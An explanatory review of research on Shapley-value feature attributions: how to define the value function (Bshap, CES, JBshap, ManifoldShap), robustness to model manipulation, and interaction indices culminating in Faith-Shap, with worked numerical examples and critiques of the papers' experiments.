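# Pradeep Ravikumar's work on Shapley values and interaction indices for explaining models

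## Shapley values as explanations, and what they left undecided by 2021

Shapley values divide a machine-learning model's prediction for one input among that input's features, such as a loan applicant's age and income. Pradeep Ravikumar, of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote two papers on choices the method leaves open. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), Chih-Kuan Yeh, Kuan-Yun Lee, Frederick Liu and Ravikumar asked what a model's output should mean when some features are absent. In *Faith-Shap* (2022), Che-Ping Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar asked how to score features that act together.

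### Cooperative games and the Shapley formula

The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve jointly. A cooperative game consists of d players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. The number might be the profit that a group of firms would earn by working together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing out the total among the individual players. Suppose that they join one at a time. When player i joins a coalition S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. That amount depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over all d! possible orders of arrival:

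φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, player 1's contribution has a weight of 1/3 when player 1 joins nobody, 1/6 when they join only player 2, 1/6 when they join only player 3, and 1/3 when they join both.

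Four axioms single out this formula:

- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each player's score is the same weighted sum of that player's scores in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal scores.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all players) minus v(no players).

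Once v is fixed, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Without linearity, other rules satisfy the remaining three. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe one that gives every dummy zero and splits the total equally among the rest. They also quote a game theory textbook that calls the additivity part of linearity "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy.

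### What v means for a trained model

To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and the model's output f(x) as the total to divide. In game theory v is given, but a trained model doesn't come with one, because f needs a value for every feature. A model that predicts loan defaults from age, income and debt has no output for age alone. As Yeh and colleagues put it, the analyst has a model, a data distribution p and an input x, and has to construct v from these. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which v to use, because it holds for any v. An early solution was to retrain the model on every subset of the d features, but this takes 2ᵈ models, and the result doesn't explain any single one of them. Two ways of constructing v that keep the original model became the main candidates.

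Baseline Shapley, or Bshap, replaces the absent features with values from a reference input x′, the baseline, which is often all zeros or the data average:

v(S) = f(xₛ; x′₋ₛ)

Here xₛ stands for the input's values on the features in S, and x′₋ₛ for the baseline's values on the rest. A common variant averages v(S) over many baselines drawn from the data. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) show in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that the resulting scores are the average of the scores for each baseline.

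Conditional expectation Shapley, or CES, uses the average output over inputs that share the present features' values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

Researchers call CES an on-manifold value function because it fills in absent features consistently with the data distribution (the "manifold" is the region of the input space where real data lie). Bshap and its many-baseline variant are off-manifold because they fill in absent features without regard to the present ones. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the popular software package SHAP in 2017, defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation. But Kumar and colleagues point out that SHAP's general-purpose algorithm draws the absent features independently of the present ones, so in effect it computes off-manifold values.

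A small example shows how much the two can differ. It has two binary features that usually agree, with p(1,1) = p(0,0) = 0.4 and p(1,0) = p(0,1) = 0.1. The model outputs the first feature, f(x) = x₁. The input to explain is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

| Coalition | Bshap | Bshap averaged over baselines from the data | CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
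| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores of features 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.35, 0.15) |

The CES column contains 0.8 because x₂ = 1 half of the time, and x₁ = 1 in four fifths of those cases. Feature 1 raises v from 0.5 to 1 when it comes first and from 0.8 to 1 when it comes second, an average increase of 0.35. Feature 2 raises v from 0.5 to 0.8 when it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second, an average increase of 0.15. These averages are the two features' scores, and they sum to 0.5, as efficiency requires.

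So CES gives a positive score to a feature that does not appear in the model. Bshap gives that feature zero, but computing this score requires running the model on (1,0) and (0,1), combinations that are uncommon in the data. This conflict would disappear if the two features were independent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) proved in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that CES coincides with the many-baseline version of Bshap when features are independent.

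### The dispute of 2019 to 2021

In real data, the mixed inputs can be much stranger than (1,0). Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, describe people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them may be meaningless, but it still enters the scores.

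Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, based their case for on-manifold values mainly on this "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem. They also argued that two models that behave identically on the data deserve the same explanation, since many different functions agree on all realistic inputs. Suppose the two features in the example above always agreed, so that (1,0) and (0,1) never occurred. The models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ would then give the same output for every realistic input. Bshap scores the first model (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), while CES gives both (0.25, 0.25).

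Frye and colleagues tested the idea on US census records, with a neural network that predicted from 13 features whether a person earned over $50,000. They then fine-tuned the network, penalizing any change in output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5% of the data. The off-manifold score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the two networks had similar on-manifold scores. They concluded that off-manifold values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

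The two sides disagreed about whether anything was hidden. Sundararajan and Najmi, both of Google, considered nearly the same situation and drew the opposite conclusion. If a fairness rule forbids a model to use a feature, and the model does not use it, a positive CES score would wrongly lead an auditor to believe that it does. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten available features, and CES gave nonzero scores to the other seven. On this view, the census network's score of zero for sex correctly describes the function. It does not show whether other features act as stand-ins for sex, which is what Frye and colleagues wanted to know.

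CES satisfies the axioms, so they cannot settle this. In the two-feature example, feature 2 is not a dummy in the CES game because it raises v from 0.5 to 0.8. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that the axioms then hold for v but have no natural interpretation for the model f, which is what people want to understand. They proposed a stronger dummy axiom, under which any feature that never changes f must get zero. They proved that Bshap is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, symmetry and two further conditions on how scores respond to changes in a feature's units or value. However, the theorem takes the baseline as given. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) says that an all-zeros baseline yields odd scores because what zero means for a feature can be arbitrary. Sundararajan and Najmi also conceded that Bshap is likely to construct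 unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels blacked out.

Their further objection, that CES violates linearity, is weaker than it looks. Their example has two features, x and y, and two models, y² and x. They scored each model with only its own feature as a player, then scored the sum of the models with both features as players, and the separate scores did not add up to the scores for the sum. They do add up if both features are players throughout. Feature y then scores 11.25 for the first model, 2 for the second and 13.25 for the sum (treating the explained input as very rare, as their example does). The example actually shows that CES scores depend on which features are counted as players. Kumar and colleagues make that point directly, noting that adding an exact copy of one feature to the data changes the CES scores of the other features, even though the model behaves just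 as before. An auditor who lists both a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy will get different numbers from one who lists only the sensitive feature.

Frye and colleagues had better evidence from a case where the right answer is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden binary variable. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. A good explanation of why a point is an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. The off-manifold explanations failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while the on-manifold error rate was far lower. The detector's outputs showed that splicing values from different points together creates new outliers, so the calculation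 was measuring an effect of its own splicing. This failure is hard to dismiss as a mere difference in preference about what to explain. The test does favor CES in one respect, because the experimenters had built the data and could sample from the exact conditional distributions.

Those distributions are usually unknown, so an analyst has to estimate one for each coalition. The obvious estimate averages f over the data points that match the input on the features in S, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed why this fails for continuous features. If every value in the input is unique in the dataset, the only match for any nonempty coalition is the input itself. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average output, and the later ones get nothing, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model. In the diabetes data, adding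 a tiny amount of noise gave body mass index and sex identical scores. An analyst can loosen the matching, but it is unclear by how much.

Frye and colleagues offered two ways around this. One trains a generative model to fill in absent features, and the other trains a second network to predict f(x) directly from partial inputs. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, where the exact averages were available for comparison, the second network had a mean squared error of 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for off-manifold splicing and a best achievable error of 0.0436. This is a good result, but the data were easy, and the method relies on a second black box to explain the first.

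Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP's creators Lundberg and Lee, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that which side was right depended on the application. In their view, a rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about the model and should want an explanation that is true to the data.

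They ran an experiment for each case. On data from a peer-to-peer lender, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set them one by one to the average. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with off-manifold scores than with CES. This result was nearly guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, for which a feature's off-manifold score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and that is exactly the change in log odds that the test measures. For the biological case, they used real gene-expression data from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. With a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, ranking by CES recovered more of the 40. But a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with off-manifold scores,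 and it took seconds to fit, while computing CES took six hours. So even for questions about the data, CES was not the only way to get the benefit. Chen and colleagues thought that being true to the model was the best choice for most uses of explainable AI.

Some researchers were dissatisfied with leaving the choice of value function to the user. Kumar and colleagues called the choice a "catch-22" and took it as a reason to doubt Shapley explanations altogether. Yeh and colleagues sought a single value function that accounts for both model and data, by multiplying the model's output by the data density. Practice still varies. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats CES as the standard formulation, whereas *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice and recommends that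 every paper name the one it uses.

### Features that matter only together

Even if the argument over v were settled, a list of single-feature scores would not show how features interact. An example is the pair of models f(x) = x₁x₂ and g(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, each with two binary features, input (1,1) and baseline (0,0). Under Bshap, v for f is 0 for every coalition except the full one, where it is 1, so neither feature has any effect without the other. For g, each feature contributes one half whether or not the other is present. Both models get the scores (0.5, 0.5), even though the features interact only in f.

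A rearrangement of the Shapley formula that Herren and colleagues use shows why. It writes v as a sum of pieces, one for each coalition, where the piece for S is the part of v(S) that no smaller coalition inside S accounts for. The Shapley value splits each piece equally among the members of its coalition. With three features, feature 1 receives all of its own piece, half of each piece it shares with one other feature, and a third of the piece shared by all three. Its score is the sum of these shares, so the score alone can't show how much came from each piece.

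Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, its zero average makes the expected product zero, so only the full coalition has a nonzero value. As a result, every feature gets a Shapley value of f(x)/d, even if one is a hundred times larger than the others.

The missing information may be the interesting part for a model that processes text, because a phrase can have a different effect from its words taken separately. Tsai and colleagues therefore wanted to score groups of features as well as single ones. The four axioms extend to groups fairly easily, but many different rules then satisfy all of them.

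## 2022: a value function that multiplies the model's output by the data density

The dispute over Bshap and CES was partly about manipulation. Dylan Slack and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a developer could hide a model's bias from off-manifold scores by changing the model only on unrealistic inputs, so that it still treated real people as before. Frye and colleagues presented on-manifold values as a remedy. Yeh and colleagues argued that CES scores can also be manipulated, and looked for a value function that would resist manipulation.

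### A definition of robustness

Their definition of a "strong T-robust" value function compares two models, f₁ and f₂, under the same data density p. If |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · p(x) is at most ε for every input x, then v(S) must differ by at most Tε between the two models for every coalition S. The models can therefore differ more where data are rare. With ε = 0.01, they can differ by at most 0.01 where the density is 1, but by up to 1 where it is 0.01.

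Bshap and CES both fail this test for every finite T. The proof uses two independent standard normal features, the model f₁(x) = x₁, a baseline of zero and an input (0, t). The altered model f₂ adds 1 to the output whenever x₂ is exactly t. For the coalition {2}, both Bshap and CES give v = 0 under f₁ and v = 1 under f₂. If t = 4, the density at the input is about 0.00005, so T would have to be nearly 19,000 to allow a change of 1. If t = 5, T would have to be about 1.7 million. CES fails because it conditions on x₂ = t, which discards the information that this value is rare.

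The example is less damaging than it looks, because the model's output for the explained input changed from 0 to 1, and the explanation arguably should change too. Any value function with v(all features) = f(x) fails the definition, since f can change a lot at a rare x. The definition therefore excludes every method whose scores account for the model's actual output at all inputs, which the paper does not discuss.

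Frye and colleagues were also right in a narrower sense. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that the CES value of a coalition changes by at most the largest difference between the two models on the data manifold. For Bshap and its many-baseline variant, the limit is the largest difference over all inputs, including impossible ones. This result is compatible with the example because a normal distribution gives every input some density, so the altered inputs are rare but possible. CES protects against changes at impossible inputs, but the stricter definition also requires protection against changes at rare ones.

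That guarantee assumes exact conditional expectations. Frye and colleagues trained a second network to estimate them. Yeh and colleagues proved that this network's training error on a finite dataset is smallest when it outputs, for each partial input, the average of f over the matching training points. That average gives every feature an equal score when the input's values are unique, so a network flexible enough to reach the minimum would do the same.

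They illustrated this with the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, a third feature that the model ignores, and the input (3, −3, 10). Even with 100,000 data points, a learned estimate of CES gave the third feature more credit than the average of the other two. Another estimate, which sampled from a fitted density, gave it close to zero credit once it had more than 10,000 points. The input is extreme, with a third feature ten standard deviations from the mean. Yeh and colleagues also concede that strong regularization (penalties that keep a network simple) may prevent the convergence, which is consistent with the low error of Frye and colleagues' network on the drug survey. Frye and colleagues had offered a generative model as an alternative, but when Yeh and colleagues trained one on small photographs, it altered pixels that it should have kept and changed the color of a truck.

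### Deriving v from axioms

The classical Shapley axioms govern how scores follow from v. Yeh and colleagues instead placed axioms on v itself, as a function of the model f, the density p, the input x and the baseline x′:

- Linearity: if f is a weighted sum of two models, v is the same weighted sum of their values, and likewise for p.
- Symmetry: if f, p, x and x′ all treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition gives the same value.
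- Dummy: adding a feature that affects neither f nor p leaves v unchanged.
- Null: v(no features) depends only on f and p at the baseline.
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on f and p at inputs that share x's values on S.
- Efficiency: v(all features) − v(no features) = f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
- Robustness: v is strong T-robust for some finite T.

Their theorem states that only one value function satisfies all seven:

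v(S) = f(xₛ; x′₋ₛ) × p(xₛ; x′₋ₛ)

Joint baseline Shapley (JBshap) runs the model on the same mixed input as Bshap and multiplies the output by the data density at that input, so an unrealistic input gets little weight. If the model outputs the probability of a class, the product is the joint density of that class and the mixed input.

The proof first shows that v(S) can depend only on two numbers, the values of f and p at the mixed input. It replaces f and p with versions that fix the features in S at their values in x, whatever the input. This leaves v(S) unchanged by set relevance. The features in S affect neither new function, so v(S) equals v(no features) for these functions by the dummy axiom. The null axiom implies that this value depends only on the new f and p at the baseline, which equal the original f and p at the mixed input.

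So v(S) = G(f, p), where f and p now stand for those two numbers. By linearity, multiplying f or p by any constant multiplies G by the same constant, so G(f, p) = f × G(1, p) = f × p × G(1, 1). Efficiency then sets G(1, 1) to 1.

In the earlier two-feature example, the density is 0.4 if the features agree and 0.1 if they differ. JBshap therefore gives v = 0 for no features, 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for {1}, 0 for {2} and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for both. Feature 1 adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its score is 0.25. Feature 2 adds nothing when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its score is 0.15. Feature 2 gets a positive score even though it doesn't affect the model's output, because adding it to feature 1 raises the density from 0.1 to 0.4. The scores sum to 0.4, although the model's output rises from 0 to 1.

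Yeh and colleagues also defined a version that averages v over many baselines. If the baselines are spread evenly over all possible values, CES equals this version divided by the density of the present features' values, up to a constant. Dividing by this density makes CES computationally intensive and sensitive to changes at rare values.

### How much the uniqueness theorem shows

The last step of the proof depends on the definition of linearity in p, which the paper states in two ways. The main text allows any non-negative weights, while the appendix requires the weights to sum to 1, which makes the combination a mixture of two distributions. The paper does not compare the two versions.

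If the axiom allows any non-negative weights, doubling p must double v, so the axiom assumes that v is proportional to the density. This excludes Bshap, which ignores p. Anyone who doubted that v should be multiplied by the density would have no reason to accept the axiom, especially since 2p is not a probability density.

With mixtures only, the axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy, null and set relevance leave a whole family of value functions:

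v = f × (ap + b)

Here a and b are constants, and f and p are again taken at the mixed input. JBshap has a = 1 and b = 0, while Bshap has a = 0 and b = 1, so Bshap satisfies all five axioms. Robustness requires b = 0, since otherwise a change to the model where p is almost zero would still affect v substantially. Efficiency also requires b = 0, along with a = 1, but this is because the axiom itself includes the product f·p.

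On this reading, the argument for JBshap rests on robustness, and the paper's remark that uniqueness up to a constant needs neither robustness nor efficiency doesn't hold. The theorem still shows that a value function of this kind can resist changes at rare inputs only by weighting the output by the density, but it gives no reason beyond robustness to want that weighting.

### The experiments

JBshap needs the density only at inputs that mix x with the baseline. To estimate it, Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real inputs from inputs with randomly chosen features set to the baseline. If the classifier gives an input probability c of being real, they take the density at that input to be proportional to c/(1 − c).

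They tested robustness on census records, using a network that predicted high incomes and had a deliberate bias involving sex. They changed the network's behavior in low-density regions while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test points. The score for sex then turned negative under Bshap and fell by more than half under CES, but barely moved under JBshap. This agrees with the theory, but the test favored JBshap because the same density estimate marked out the low-density regions and supplied JBshap's weights, so the changes fell where JBshap gives the model's output little weight. For one of the two CES estimates, they altered the second network that computes the explanation, which is a different kind of attack from altering the model.

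A second experiment used an image classifier trained on 50 classes from the ImageNet photo collection. In a deletion test, the researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels first and track how quickly a chosen quantity falls. A smaller area under the curve means that the scores found the pixels that mattered. The averages over 50 images were:

| Quantity tracked | JBshap | Bshap | CES |
|---|---|---|---|
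| f·p | 0.207 | 0.27 | 0.348 |
| f alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

JBshap and Bshap each did best on the quantity they divide among the pixels, which is f·p for JBshap and f for Bshap. The bottom row matters for a user who wants to know which pixels drive the classifier's output, and there JBshap improved only slightly on CES. In the pictures, JBshap highlighted smaller areas, such as an alligator's head where the other methods highlighted the whole animal. The smaller areas may come partly from a shortcut in the calculation, which set v to zero whenever fewer than 80% of the pixels were present. The scores therefore reflect what a pixel adds to an almost complete image.

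JBshap's density classifier also trained faster, taking 74 seconds compared with 2,976 seconds for the network that estimated CES. But computing the scores for a single image took around 1,800 seconds with any of the three methods, so the time saved in training was less than the time needed to score two images. The saving would matter more for a model trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the CES network would take much longer to train.

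### The objection that JBshap explains another function

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, objected that JBshap explains f·p rather than f. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product f·p. The version of JBshap that averages over baselines therefore gives x₁ a score of zero for every input and all the credit to x₂, which the model never uses. On all 500 points tested, this version ranked x₂ first, while the many-baseline variant of Bshap ranked x₁ first.

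They chose the function to produce this cancellation, but its average under the normal distribution is infinite, so the many-baseline scores exist only for a finite sample. However, the objection doesn't depend on exact cancellation. The function exp(x₁²/4) has a finite average and grows as x₁ moves away from zero, but its product with the density shrinks. So with a baseline of zero, Bshap gives x₁ a positive score and JBshap gives it a negative one. JBshap has a similar problem with a constant model. If f = 1 everywhere, v(S) is the density at the mixed input, and the scores sum to p(x) − p(x′) even though the model ignores every feature.

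This objection doesn't contradict what Yeh and colleagues claimed. They wanted v to reflect both the model and the data, they pointed out that JBshap is Bshap applied to f·p, and their dummy axiom guarantees a zero only for features that affect neither f nor p. The drawback of that aim is that a JBshap score combines a feature's effect on the output with its effect on how common the input is, and a reader can't separate the two. In the exponential example, x₁ affects both the model and the density but still gets zero.

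Taufiq and colleagues also thought the robustness definition too narrow, because it limits how far the models may differ at every input with positive density. Their definition limits the difference only within a fixed region of the input space. If two models differ by at most δ inside the region, v may change by at most Tδ, however much they differ outside it. JBshap fails this requirement because a large enough change in the output outweighs a small density. CES and the off-manifold functions also fail it whenever some of the data lie outside the region.

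Their alternative, ManifoldShap, fills in absent features independently of the present ones but discards any mixed input that falls outside a chosen region, such as the set of inputs whose density is above a cutoff. The value v(S) is the average output over the remaining mixed inputs. The method never runs the model outside the region, so changes to the model there have no effect. ManifoldShap satisfies the new definition with T = 1, and for inputs inside the region it satisfies the older one with T = 1/cutoff.

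ManifoldShap's scores depend heavily on the choice of region. In the two-feature example, a cutoff below 0.1 keeps all four inputs, so ManifoldShap gives the off-manifold scores (0.5, 0). A cutoff between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps only (1,1) and (0,0). Fixing either feature at 1 leaves (1,1) as the only allowed input, so v is 0.5 for the empty coalition and 1 for every other. Both features score 0.25, although the model uses only one. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found in a simulation that ManifoldShap behaved much like CES when two features had a correlation of 0.99.

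At a correlation of 0.85, with a model that outputs x₁, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of 500 points, compared with about 20% for averaged-baseline JBshap and more than 30% for CES. After a change to the model outside the region, the share was about 10% for ManifoldShap and over 50% for the off-manifold scores. These tests use the off-manifold scores of the unaltered model as the ground truth, a standard that supporters of CES would reject. ManifoldShap also has a built-in advantage, because its authors proved that it stays as close to those scores' sampling distribution as their definition of robustness permits.

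JBshap would still have done poorly by this standard with better density estimates. In a test with 50 features, where the model relied on a single feature for realistic inputs, the averaged-baseline version ranked that feature first for only 13.1% of points, even when it used the exact density. ManifoldShap ranked it first for 81.0%.

### Value functions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use the older value functions. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) use the many-baseline variant of Bshap, which recent papers usually call "interventional" or "marginal", and the second paper describes it as the most common one. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues compute the same variant in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), with ordinary Bshap as a special case. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many)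 Shapley Values* (2025) covers this variant, CES and Bshap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the same three as the canonical value functions, and none of them weights the output by the density.

CES still has defenders. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, prefers it when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, but says that the choice between CES and the marginal function "is not a settled matter". He also notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the marginal function.

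The problem that led to JBshap also remains. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), interventional scores still depend on the model's values outside the data, and changing those values can produce a particular explanation without affecting the model's behavior on the data. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also places requirements on v itself, but different ones. It requires that a feature score zero exactly when it is irrelevant to the prediction, and that v also work for classifiers that output labels instead of numbers. JBshap meets neither, because it gives credit to a feature that the model ignores and has to multiply a numeric output by a density.

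## 2022 to 2023: the derivation of Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues' method works with any value function v, such as Bshap, CES or JBshap. It scores every group of features up to a maximum size ℓ that the user chooses. With ℓ = 2, it scores single features and pairs.

### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

Suppose that features i and j join a coalition T that contains neither of them. Their discrete derivative at T is the change in v when both join, minus the changes when each joins alone:

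Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For the earlier model x₁x₂, with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), the derivative at the empty coalition is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For (x₁ + x₂)/2 it is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0. The derivative therefore distinguishes two models that have the same Shapley values. A positive derivative means that the features reinforce each other, and a negative derivative means that they overlap, as two near-copies of the same measurement would. The definition extends to larger groups, so the derivative for three features is the change in Δᵢⱼv when the third feature joins the coalition.

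The Möbius coefficient of a coalition S is the discrete derivative of the whole of S at the empty coalition:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sum runs over every T inside S, including S itself. This coefficient is the piece for S in the earlier rearrangement of the Shapley formula, so adding up m(T) for all T inside S gives v(S). Every game is therefore a weighted sum of unanimity games, one for each coalition T, in which v is 1 if all of T is present and 0 otherwise. The weights are the Möbius coefficients. If a rule satisfies linearity, its scores in the unanimity games determine its scores in all games.

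### Why the four axioms stop being enough

The Shapley axioms extend to groups as follows:

- Linearity: the score of every group is linear in v.
- Symmetry: if two features play the same role in v, swapping one for the other in a group leaves the group's score unchanged.
- Dummy: a group gets zero if it contains a feature that never changes v.
- Efficiency: the scores of all groups of up to ℓ features sum to v(all features) − v(no features).

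In the unanimity game for three features, if only single features receive scores, symmetry makes the three scores equal and efficiency makes each of them 1/3. With ℓ = 2, symmetry gives every feature the same score x and every pair the same score y, and efficiency requires only that 3x + 3y = 1. A rule could therefore set x = 1/3 and y = 0, or x = 0 and y = 1/3. The scores are similarly undetermined in every unanimity game with two or more features, so infinitely many rules satisfy all four axioms.

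### Two earlier remedies

In 1999 Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens removed this freedom with a recursive axiom. It sets the score of a pair {i, j} equal to i's score when j is always present minus i's score when j is always absent. If the single-feature scores are Shapley values, the axiom determines the pair scores, then the scores of triples, and so on. The result is the Shapley interaction index:

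φ(S) = Σ [ |T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T)

The sum runs over all coalitions T that contain no member of S.

This index violates efficiency. The Shapley values of single features already sum to v(all features) − v(no features), so the scores of pairs are extra. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) showed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that in a unanimity game for n features, each pair scores 1/(n − 1), so the pair scores alone sum to n/2, although v never exceeds 1. Tsai and colleagues object that such scores no longer divide up the prediction. They also find the recursive axiom less natural than the original four, because it mainly serves to secure uniqueness.

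Dhamdhere and colleagues kept efficiency but replaced the recursive axiom with one about unanimity games, because they wanted to keep the effects of large groups out of the scores of small ones. In the game for T, any group smaller than ℓ that is only part of T must score zero. The groups of exactly ℓ features inside T then share the total equally. In the resulting Shapley–Taylor index, the score of a group smaller than ℓ is its Möbius coefficient, which is its effect when all other features are absent. The index is named after the Taylor series, in which the lower-order terms are derivatives at a starting point and a final term collects the remainder.

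Tsai and colleagues object that the small groups' scores don't depend on what happens in larger coalitions, which also distorts the scores at the maximum order. Their example is a task for eleven people. One person alone produces nothing, while a larger team produces one unit per person minus 0.2 for each pair. A team of five produces 5 − 2 = 3 units, and all eleven produce 11 − 11 = 0. With ℓ = 2, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each person zero, because a person alone produces nothing. Since the total is also zero, every pair gets zero too. The scores don't reflect that every team of two to ten people produces something. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule for teams. The example suits Faith-Shap, since the game exactly follows a formula in people and pairs except when someone works alone.

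### Shapley values as a best fit

Instead of adding another axiom of this kind, Tsai and colleagues started from a different property of Shapley values. The scores of the features in a coalition S, added together, approximate v(S). Abraham Charnes and colleagues had shown in 1988 that Shapley values are the best such approximation if the squared errors have suitable weights. SHAP's general-purpose algorithm relies on this fact. Tsai and colleagues added terms for groups, so that the scores φ minimize

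Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ φ(T) ]²

The outer sum runs over all coalitions S, and the inner sum runs over the groups T inside S with at most ℓ features. The empty group's score acts as the intercept. With eleven features and ℓ = 2, 67 scores must approximate 2,048 values of v. An exact fit is usually impossible, so the result depends on the weights μ. Tsai and colleagues call an index that minimizes this expression for some positive weights a Faith-Interaction index, and they worked out which weights each axiom allows.

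Linearity holds for any weights, because the solution of a least-squares problem is linear in the values it fits. Symmetry holds exactly when μ(S) depends only on the size of S. The dummy axiom restricts the weights further. For example, suppose there are three features and v is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, so feature 3 is a dummy. Suppose also that the single-feature scores must match v exactly at the empty and full coalitions. If one-feature and two-feature coalitions have equal weight, the scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0). If two-feature coalitions have twice the weight of one-feature coalitions, the scores are (5/9, 5/9, −1/9), so the dummy gets a negative score instead of zero.

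Theorem 16 of the paper covers the case where every weight is finite. Linearity, symmetry and dummy then leave only two free parameters, a and b, however many features there are. If the weights sum to 1, a is the total weight of the coalitions that contain a given feature, and b is the total for those that contain a given pair. The paper gives the weights as a long alternating sum, but when b is at least a², the weight of a coalition S is also the probability of selecting exactly the features in S when each feature is included independently with probability q. Here q is itself drawn once for all features from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and a and b are the averages of q and q².

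With a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, q is always 1/2 and every coalition has the same weight. This choice gives the Faith-Banzhaf index. Instead of efficiency, the index satisfies an axiom about merging two features into one. Game theorists had already solved the equal-weights problem.

Efficiency requires the fit to be exact at two coalitions, the empty one and the full one. This happens for every v only if both have infinite weight, so Theorem 16 no longer applies directly. But the limiting case is easy to see in the description with q. As b approaches a, q is almost always close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the weight moves to the empty and full coalitions. The weights of the others shrink, but their proportions settle at

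μ(S) ∝ (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. These are the weights that produce Shapley values when ℓ = 1. Theorem 19 states that exactly one Faith-Interaction index satisfies all four axioms, and that it has these weights for every ℓ. This index is Faith-Shap. Its scores have a closed form:

φ(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ − |S|) × [ |S| / (ℓ + |S|) ] × C(ℓ, |S|) × Σ [ C(|T| − 1, ℓ) / C(|T| + ℓ − 1, ℓ + |S|) ] × m(T)

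The sum runs over coalitions T that contain S and have more than ℓ features. The score of S is its own Möbius coefficient plus a share of the coefficients of these larger coalitions, which have no scores of their own. For ℓ = 2, a coalition of t > 2 features contributes 6/(t(t + 1)) of its coefficient to the score of each pair inside it and −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) to the score of each feature. These shares add up to 1, but those of the single features are negative.

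When ℓ = 2, all three indices score a pair by averaging the same discrete derivatives Δᵢⱼv(T) over coalitions T, but with different weights. The Shapley interaction index gives each coalition size the same total weight. Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small coalitions, and Faith-Shap gives more to medium-sized ones.

### The three-feature example

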